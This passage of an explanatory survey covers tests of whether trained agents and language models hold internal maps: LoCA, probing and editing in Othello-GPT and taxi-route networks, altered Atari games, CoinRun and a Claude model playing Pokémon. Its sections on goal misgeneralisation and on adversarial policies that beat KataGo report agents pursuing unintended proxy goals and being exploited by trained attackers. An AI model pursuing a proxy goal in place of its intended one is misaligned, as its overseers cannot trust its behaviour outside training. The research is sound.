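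The kind of model mattered as much as having one. Regret was about 1,700 with a model that predicted one step ahead, about 24,900 with one that predicted two steps, and about 34,800 with one that predicted five. The longer predictions assumed that the agent would keep behaving as before, so the models included its old route.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, which held the best results on Atari at the time, on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's regret was about 2,200 at its best setting and over 6,000 at its worst, against 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero used the new information better than Sarsa did, but it still needed retraining on a simple task.

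Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test because they doubted that the amount of retraining in Phase 3 reveals much about a model. Most agents can relearn once they see the whole game again. The new version tests the agent during Phase 2 from starting points all over the game and gives a yes-or-no result. A method is adaptive if it comes close to the best possible score in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. If it never masters Phase 1, the test is inconclusive.

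Wan and colleagues compared three methods that learned a model of a small grid. All three did equally well in Phase 1, but only one adapted. The second re-estimated only the value of its current state, so the change at T1 never affected its values beyond the one-way passage. Wan and colleagues think a similar weakness partly explains MuZero's result. The third used a two-step model tied to its old behaviour. Sarsa did not adapt at all, but it scored higher in Phase 2 than these last two methods because it kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Judged by scores alone, Sarsa would have seemed more adaptive than either.

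The researchers also tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, which plans with a learned model, on a simulated robot arm with two targets. Neither agent adapted in Phase 2, whether they kept the old experience in its replay buffer or cleared it first. When they kept it, the old experience prevented the model from correcting its overestimate of the reward at T1. When they cleared it, the model learned the new reward at T1, but training overwrote part of the map and the model's predictions elsewhere became completely wrong. They found these faults by plotting each model's predicted rewards across the game. The agents that kept the old experience also did poorly in Phase 3, when they could learn from the whole game again.

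These failures came from how the agents learned, and later researchers found ways round them. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues got both agents to adapt substantially better by discarding only the old experience close to new observations. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup used separate models for different parts of the game, which also allowed PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt.

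Researchers disagree about how much passing such a test proves. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues hold that adapting in this way is impossible without an internal world model. Van Seijen and colleagues are more cautious, noting that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. The successor agent of Russek and colleagues supports their caution. After exploring at random, it adapted to a moved reward, although it stored expected visits to each state rather than where each move leads.

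LoCA also requires the agent to keep learning in Phase 2, so it evaluates the agent and its training method together. It doesn't measure exploration, because the experimenter places the agent where the game has changed.

### Removing a suspected cue

Suppose a red tile lay beside the goal in every training game, and the developer suspects that the agent heads for red tiles. The developer can test this by moving the tile to another corner and leaving the goal where it was. An agent that follows the tile should walk to that corner. Removing the tile would be a less specific test, because an agent that failed may need the tile or may have been confused by the changed picture. As a sham change, the developer can add a blue tile of the same size, which should make no difference.

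If the cue is in the agent's memory, the experimenter can edit the memory instead of the screen, as Suau and colleagues did with the colour signal in the T-maze. It is best to repeat the edit at several points along the path, because their trained agent responded to the signal only in the first cell.

An agent that passes this test doesn't depend on the removed cue. It may still depend on another cue, or follow a memorised route without using any, so removing a cue is a poor test for a map unless the experimenter also adds a wall or changes the starting cell.

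### Three ways to misread a failure or a success

An agent can seem to lack a map when it is only misreading unfamiliar images. If a new background colour makes it fail, it may still know how the maze connects but misread where it is. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes how this can happen. If an agent trains only on the states along its best paths, the background colour may correlate with the right action there by chance, and the agent is likely to learn to rely on it. The agent then tends to fail with new colours, and also with familiar colours in reachable states that it hasn't visited. Training on more of the reachable states weakens the correlation. To tell whether an agent lacks a map or is misreading the images, an experimenter can rearrange familiar walls and tiles without introducing new ones, or give the agent its position directly if it can accept that input.

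An agent that scores lower on an altered game may look brittle when the game has just become harder. In Pong, for example, scores from different starting positions aren't comparable, because a player who starts late in the game can't reach the full 21 points. Researchers can guard against this mistake by comparing the agent with a second one that has had the same amount of training on the altered game. If the second agent also fails, the result is inconclusive, since the altered game may be unsolvable or the training method may be unable to learn it.

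The third mistake is treating a robust reactive policy as a planner. A table with the right action for all 25 cells passes every test that uses a new starting cell, but it contains no map. In a less artificial case, Lan and colleagues gave SAC agents extra practice from states on the agents' own earlier paths, which cut failures in the relay test by more than two thirds in most settings. The agents had learned to recover from many more postures, but they still had no model to plan with.

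Combining changes makes a purely reactive explanation less likely. With a fixed start, the grid allows 24 positions for the goal and 23 for a single wall, which gives 552 combinations. An experimenter can keep most of these out of training, though a network might still learn a general reaction to walls and goals that works in the combinations it hasn't seen. If the agent has a separate search, the experimenter can cut the search short and check whether the agent's score falls more in the altered games than in the original. A single network has no separate search to cut short, and its behaviour may fit both explanations equally well.

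## Looking inside the network for a map

When an agent's behaviour could come from either a map or a memorised route, researchers can look for the map in the network's internal activity, the numbers its layers compute between observation and action. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as the position of a wall, from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network contains the information. To test whether the network uses it to choose moves, researchers have to change the internal activity and observe how the agent behaves.

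### Reading a wall from a layer of numbers

Suppose an agent has trained on many versions of the 25-cell grid, with walls in different places, and sees only the cells next to its own. A developer wants to know whether the agent remembers a wall on (4,1) after walking away, and can test this by probing the network in four steps.

1. With learning off, run the agent through several thousand games, half of them with a wall on (4,1). Three moves after the agent last stood beside that cell, record the activity of one layer and whether the wall was there.
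2. Set some of the mazes aside for testing.
3. Train the probe on the other records, without changing the agent. A linear probe multiplies each number in the layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of its own, so it can pick up more complicated patterns.
4. Measure how often the probe is right about the mazes set aside, then repeat the procedure for the network's other layers.

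The probe's accuracy means little without controls. Random guessing would be right half the time here, but an untrained copy of the network is a better baseline, because even random weights pass on some of the input. A large probe may also compute the answer itself or memorise its examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed in 2019 that researchers also train the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence of what the network has learned.

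The agent's position can also make the probe's results misleading. A wall on (4,1) makes the agent turn upward at (3,1), so three moves later it is in a different cell than it would be without the wall. A probe could then predict the wall from the agent's position alone. The developer can rule this out by comparing only games in which the agent is in the same cell.

### Changing the map and watching the move

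A network can carry information that it never uses. If the agent sees the whole maze on screen, the layout of the walls may still be readable from the network's activations several layers in, even when the agent always walks the same memorised route.

To test whether the agent uses the map, the developer changes the activity of a layer until the probe reads "blocked" for (4,1) instead of "free", then runs the rest of the network. At (3,1), an agent that uses its map should now go up instead of right. Neither a random change of the same size nor an edit that adds a wall in an irrelevant corner should have this effect. If the agent still goes right, it may be ignoring the map, or it may be using a second copy that the developer did not change.

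Probing copies of the agent saved earlier in training helps distinguish the four conditions a map can be in. Reliable probes and edits would give the following results.

| Condition of the map | Probe on the trained agent | Probe on earlier copies | Editing the trained agent's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Fails | Fails | Nothing to edit |
| Kept but unused | Succeeds | Succeeds | Move stays the same |
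| Overwritten | Fails | Succeeds | Nothing to edit |
| Works alongside the fast procedure | Succeeds | Succeeds | Move changes, perhaps only off the usual path |

### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods is on a network that plays Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of many squares, which earlier moves may have changed several times.

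In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. They trained one version on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white.

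| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predicted move is illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would misread about 47% of squares. Probes on the untrained network do much better than that, so the untrained network is the fairer baseline. Nonlinear probes read the board far more accurately from the trained networks than from the untrained one, while linear probes did only a little better. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later reduced the error of linear probes to less than 10% by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, so a failed probe is weak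 evidence that a map is missing.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the network had simply memorised games. They chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained a new network. They then tested this network on games that included that opening. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

To test whether the network used its board, they changed the colour of one square in its internal activity. They used gradient descent, the method that trains networks, but applied it to the activity $x$ instead of the weights:

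$$x'=x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board the probe reads, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers could restore the original colour from information the edit had not reached. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth to the last.

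They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 positions, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No legal game could reach these positions, so the network was computing legal moves from its internal board rather than recalling them from memorised games.

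### Whether better play discards the map

The championship network made more illegal predictions than the random-game network, and the board was harder to read from its activations. For several reasons, the experiment can't support the conclusion that learning to play well makes a network lose its map. A comparison of this kind prompted Branwen's argument that optimal agents shed their models.

The two networks were trained separately from random weights, and neither lost a good map it had already learned. The championship network was trained only to predict experts' moves, with no reward for winning, and it had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from as the other network.

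Li and colleagues also found signs that the championship network used its internal board for more than working out which moves were legal. They edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the predicted move. In the random-game network, almost all the squares that mattered were ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it used the board to predict good moves.

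It is fairer to compare networks trained on the same number of games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on both collections, with varying amounts of data. The ranges below cover the versions that had not first been trained on ordinary language.

| Training games | Illegal predictions, championship | Illegal predictions, random |
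|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| 2 million | Not available | 7.7–16.3% |
| Full collection | 3.6–5.7% | Below 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, every model made fewer illegal predictions with championship games than with random ones. The full championship collection, with just over 110,000 training games, even gave better results than two million random games. The difference between the original networks is therefore more likely due to the amount of data than to the quality of play.

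This doesn't show that the championship networks had better maps. Each network was tested on the kind of games it had trained on, and expert games resemble one another, so a network can do better on them by remembering common openings. When Yuan and Søgaard asked the models to produce two moves in a row, those trained on the full championship collection made errors in 22–28% of cases, compared with 3–6% for those trained on all the random games.

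Yuan and Søgaard's main evidence for a map is that different models represent the same games in similar ways. They looked for a linear transformation to turn one model's activity into another's, and measured how closely the results matched. After training on 20,000 random games, GPT-2 and BART reached a similarity of 93.1%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the original probes. But at that stage, GPT-2 still made illegal predictions 26.8% of the time, and BART 31.7%. Two models can evidently represent games alike before either has learned the rules well, perhaps because both respond to the same patterns in the lists of moves. Editing the internal board gives more direct evidence that a model uses a map.

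### Whether the map holds together

A network can also predict legal moves without tracking the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that stores nothing about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

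They therefore propose two measures of whether a network's map is coherent. Both count a network as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability of more than 1%. Compression tests pairs of move sequences that lead to the same state, after which the network should accept the same continuations. Distinction tests pairs that lead to different states, where some continuations are legal after one sequence but not the other. Its recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after only the correct sequence. Its precision is the share of continuations accepted after only one sequence that are in fact legal after only that sequence.

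To apply these measures, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, which they modelled as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. The researchers then had the networks give directions for new trips, sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one. Every detour left at least one route to the destination.

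| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Current intersection read correctly by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
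| Valid trips, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid trips, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, but a rough calculation suggests that it almost never recovered from a single detour. Routes in its training data averaged about 38 turns, judging by the size of the dataset. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of trips of that length will have none, and the network completed 69% of trips at that detour rate. It behaved much like an agent with a memorised route, although it could produce routes between pairs of places it had never seen together.

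The probe didn't reveal this because it read only the taxi's location. A map must also show where each turn from an intersection leads. To examine that part, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's directions. The result included streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added mistakes at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan, so a few isolated mistakes can't explain the network's faults.

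The variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than its volume. The network trained on noisy shortest routes had more than ten times as many examples as the one trained on exact routes, and about 17 times as many weights, but its compression score and its resistance to detours were no better. The random-walk network was the same size as the noisy-route network and had three times as much data, yet it did far better on every measure. Shortest routes rarely show what to do after a wrong turn, while random walks pass through many places by many different routes.

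The same measures separate the two original Othello networks more sharply than the probes do. The random-game network scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. It played legal games when it chose all its own moves, but when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of them with other legal moves, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move. The random-game network completed at least 96% of games without an illegal move, even when they replaced up to half of its moves.

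Some of the championship network's low scores may reflect its training task. A network trained to predict expert moves should give a legal move a probability below 1% if it is so bad that no expert would play it, and this could lower its distinction recall. The training task can't explain the illegal moves after detours, and it explains the compression score poorly, because good moves, like legal ones, depend on the current board and not on how the players reached it. A probe could read the board fairly well from inside the championship network, yet the network's moves depended heavily on the path to that board. These results don't show whether more expert games would have fixed this, because no comparison kept the number of games equal.

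In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the map by changing the training task instead of the routes. They trained networks on the shortest Manhattan routes to predict several turns at once, which should lead two histories with the same future to have similar internal states. But predicting further ahead can also reinforce steps that don't exist. If training shows only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, a network rewarded for getting from A to E in two steps may also strengthen the non-existent step from A to D, since D leads to E as well. To counter this, they added a penalty that keeps the predicted internal states close to those the network has when it follows the true route.

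Their best network predicted eight turns at once and used this penalty. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid trips with 1% detours from 69.2% to 73.3%, but lowered distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.285. A network trained on random walks achieved 99% valid trips at the same detour rate, so training on varied routes helped much more than training the network to predict further ahead on the same narrow ones.

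### Maps and plans in agents trained by reward

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks learned by prediction, so they can't show what reward does to a map. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that learned from reward. The agents moved through digital copies of real houses towards a goal whose position they knew. They couldn't see, and sensed only their own movement. Their networks had a recurrent memory but no component designed to hold a map, and the agents were rewarded only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

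In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Without memory, they almost always failed. Their routes were fairly inefficient because they often followed walls. They scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, where 100% means always taking the shortest path.

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from one agent at the end of a trip into a second agent at the start. The second agent scored 85.0%, because it skipped many of the first agent's detours. Agents given an empty memory, or memory from an untrained network that had been led along the same path, scored 13 points lower. The trained memory worked equally well for the trip back from the goal to the start, which a list of past actions would not have allowed, so it must have contained something about how the house was laid out.

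The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The overlap between the predicted and true open areas, as a share of the area that either covered, averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% with memory from an untrained network. The drawings sometimes included places the agent had not visited, such as the far wall of a corridor. Some of this detail came from the drawing network, which had learned what houses usually look like. The memory was also selective, since past positions on loops that led nowhere were harder to recover from it than other positions.

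These agents show that model-free training can produce a map, but the result depended on the training games. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths and succeeded every time in that house, but never in a new one. They also found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents that could see. They suspect that sight allowed simpler strategies, so these agents had less need to remember the layout.

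Researchers have also found plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent agent that had learned from reward, without a built-in model or search. They trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, their predictions formed a plan for much of the level.

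The researchers then edited the activity to favour a longer route or a different push, and the agent often carried out the altered plan, so the plans influenced its moves. The plans also improved when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect from a search. The agent has to work out a new plan for each level, so its memory does more than store a route from past games.

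### A language model before and after it reasons

A language model that writes out its reasoning may change what it represents during a single move. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text grid showing all the walls, the goal and its own position, and it chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes.

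On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But the model also tended to choose paths with keys. In one grid with two equally short paths, one path contained a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of games. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time in this grid, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make the key a shortcut feature from its earlier training.

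Researchers trained probes to read the type of each cell from the model's activity at two moments, just before it began to reason and just before it gave its move. Before reasoning, a nonlinear probe got about 70% of cells right on most grid sizes, while a linear probe never exceeded 40%. The resulting maps were blurred. The probe usually labelled the goal's cell correctly but also marked several of its neighbours as the goal. Its best single guess of the goal's position was still less than two cells off on average.

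A second type of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Arghal and colleagues report these results for the two probes.

| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All cells of the map | 75% | 60% |
| The agent's own cell | 85% | 55% |
| The goal's cell | 83% | 56% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad picture of the grid towards the choice of the next move. After reasoning, the probe was better at predicting up to four moves in a row but worse at predicting five or more. Because the longer plans became harder to read, these results don't support calling the change a switch from a map to a plan. Even before reasoning, the probe got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guesses, but real routes often repeat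 the same move, so a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing.

The fall in map accuracy may partly reflect where the researchers looked. They recorded activity from three positions in the text and three of the model's layers. A transformer can use earlier text directly, so the model still had access to the grid after reasoning, even if those three positions no longer summarised it. The information may also have stayed at those positions in a form the probe could not read, just as the first linear probes could not read the colours of Othello discs.

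Even if the map disappeared completely at those positions, the loss would differ from the lasting change that training made to the agents in the Frozen T-Maze. This model's weights stayed the same, and it received the grid again before its next move. Similarly, a person who has worked out which way to turn may stop thinking about the street map without forgetting it.

There is also little evidence so far that the model used the map decoded by the probe. Its moves were on a shortest path 82.5% of the time in the decoded map, but about 87% of the time on the true grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map. The 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so even a random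 move would be correct about half the time.

The edits were less successful than those in Othello-GPT. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the grid's text or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's text is close to showing the model a different grid, so the resulting change isn't evidence of a separate internal map.

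A better test would be to train new probes on the network's activity after reasoning, including its activity at the text of the grid, and compare them with probes on an untrained network. If the full map were still readable there, researchers could edit the position of one wall in that internal map and see whether the model chose a different move.

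## What happened when trained agents met altered games

Researchers have tested language models and agents trained on Atari, maze and platform games on altered versions of games, and have steered Go programs into positions they rarely see. Many of these agents failed, including some that beat the best human players at the original game. The causes differed, and an agent that has memorised a layout needs a different repair from one that follows a misleading cue or misjudges one kind of position.

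### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly made games easier, so that lower scores couldn't simply reflect a harder game. They had no access to the Atari games' source code, so they built HackAtari, a tool that overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. It can stop the cars in Freeway, for example, or recolour the ball in Breakout.

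The tests covered six types of agent that learn from screen pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Learning was then turned off, and the agents played up to 32 altered versions of 17 games.

For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The table gives average scores in the original game, then in the altered one.

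| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
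| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

All six types of agent did significantly worse on the variants overall. Even IMPALA lost more than half of its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. People improved in 13 of those games, usually by a lot. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

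The cause is easiest to identify in Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height nearly always indicates the ball's height. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents rely on this cue to return the ball. In the HackAtari version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The ball is as visible as before, yet PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. PPO kept 15% of its advantage over random play, while IMPALA kept 90%.

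The opponent's paddle is a shortcut feature. The correlation comes from how the opponent is programmed, not from the agent's own routine, so this isn't policy confounding. The agent's reliance on the paddle was hard to spot without changing the game. When researchers mapped which parts of the screen most affected PPO's choices, the ball and both paddles stood out, so the agent seemed to be using all the right features.

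Other variants point to other causes. Recolouring River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, below random play's 1,476. The river and the enemies behaved as before, so the drop must have come from how the agent processed the image. The Ms. Pac-Man variant changed the maze, which makes it the closest of these tests to adding a wall to a grid. PPO kept about 2% of its advantage over random play. The best agent, a variant of DQN called M-DQN, kept about a third, and people kept 63%. The agents had most likely learned a procedure fitted to the old maze, but the new maze also looks different, and the test can't separate the two causes. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people did worse because they were tired, or because they too had settled on safe paths that no longer worked.

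The human comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. It is based on changes in score, and people often started from a much lower level. In Pong, people lost heavily in both versions, and PPO's score fell to about what they had scored in the original game. M-DQN scored 1,412 in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, twice as much as people did. People always played the altered version last and had 15 minutes to adjust to it, whereas the agents could not learn at all. The human averages are also rough, because only eight or nine people played each game. For the easier version of Frostbite, the 95% interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306. None of this explains the agents' losses, which the researchers measured against the agents' own scores.

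Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the objects on the screen, or their positions, instead of raw pixels, and some of these held up better. One scored 7,948 in River Raid and 7,638 after the change of colours. Agents called SCoBots, which apply decision trees to the properties of objects, had the smallest overall drop, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But object-based agents still have to learn which objects matter, and most changes to the gameplay caused large drops in their scores.

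IMPALA's average on the variants stayed above the level that professional game testers reach in the original games. The researchers credit the way it collects and weights its experience, but it also has a more complex network than most of the other agents, and they did not test these explanations separately. Its robustness also varied between variants. In Freeway, IMPALA scored 35 when all the cars stopped but only 11 when they stopped at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 8 and 39 on the same two variants, so which agent looked more robust depended on the variant tested.

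### Running past the coin

In Kangaroo, the player climbs towards her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while PPO's fell from 13,525 to zero. They describe agents in this game as putting fighting ahead of the rescue. If so, the agents had become skilled at a different task from the one the game's designers intended.

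In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a changed game but pursues the wrong goal. Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, and the agents trained on too many of them for memorised routes to be enough. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

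When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents crossed the level as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. To check whether the agents were heading for the coin's usual position, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that an agent looking for that position could stop there or turn back. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. "Move right" is therefore a better description of what the agents had learned than "go to where the coin usually is".

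The network's estimate of future reward did not match this behaviour. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change it. The part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned two different substitutes for the coin. A developer who examined only the estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

CoinRun, like Pong, had a misleading cue. In training, moving right always led to the coin, so the agent could earn the reward without learning to distinguish moving right from reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later collect them throughout the level.

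Scores alone can overstate how well an agent has learned its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, and the small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a calculation to distinguish a wrong goal from a memorised path. In a small grid, they worked out how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some cell, $p_{\text{agt}}$, and how probable it would be under a rule with no goal behind it, $p_{\text{dev}}$. If both kinds of agent are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent has a goal is

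$$\frac{p_{\text{agt}}}{p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}}}.$$

This was 0.9999 for an agent that walks to the goal's old position after the goal has moved, and 0.067 for one that had memorised the way from start to goal and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The researchers built these paths as examples. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger games, but the same comparison works informally. An agent has kept a general skill if it takes efficient routes to the wrong place from many starting points, but not if it gets lost as soon as it leaves its path.

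Which cue an agent learns can depend on luck. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

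The agents see the screen as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. In one experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most preferred the gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green, presumably because they had learned to find their goal through the green channel rather than by its shape.

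This explanation accounts for much, but not all, of the variation. In a further experiment with 512 agents, one showed behaviour that none of the others did. A test of one agent is therefore weak evidence about another, as with Lange and Sprekeler's lever-pulling networks.

### Go programs that misjudge a ring of stones

Go programs can fail badly even when the rules haven't changed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save the stones. The opponent won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

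The opponent won by using a trick, not by being good at Go. The trick was simple enough for a human expert to learn and use to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. It also worked on other strong Go programs that the opponent had never trained against, though far less often.

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo has a map: it has the exact rules of Go and searches before every move. The network that evaluates positions for the search uses a general procedure rather than a memorised route. This procedure works in almost every position but misjudges those with rings. Searching further ahead helps only if the search reaches the capture, and giving KataGo much more search made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. The rules allow these positions, but KataGo's games against itself seldom produce them, so this is a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation in a program that plans.

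Later defences had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested a version of KataGo whose developers had added ring positions to its training. It resisted the original attack, but a newly trained opponent beat it in 91% of games. The researchers then trained attackers and defenders against each other over several rounds, and a newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against the final defender. A program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of games to an attacker.

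Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring. The defenders had apparently learned to recognise the rings they had met in training, but not to judge rings in general. This makes the flaw harder to repair than the one in CoinRun, where a few levels with a misplaced coin made a large difference.

### Games a language model has read about

A language model may start a game with something like a memorised route through it, learned from published guides in its training text instead of from practice.

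The blogger qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, tried to measure how much such knowledge helps. He had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 play two Pokémon games for 2,000 turns each. The model knew the first, the official FireRed, well enough to write down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it. The second, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, is a fan-made game released in January 2026 that was almost certainly absent from the model's training. In both games, the model saw one screenshot per turn and its own notes.

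| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
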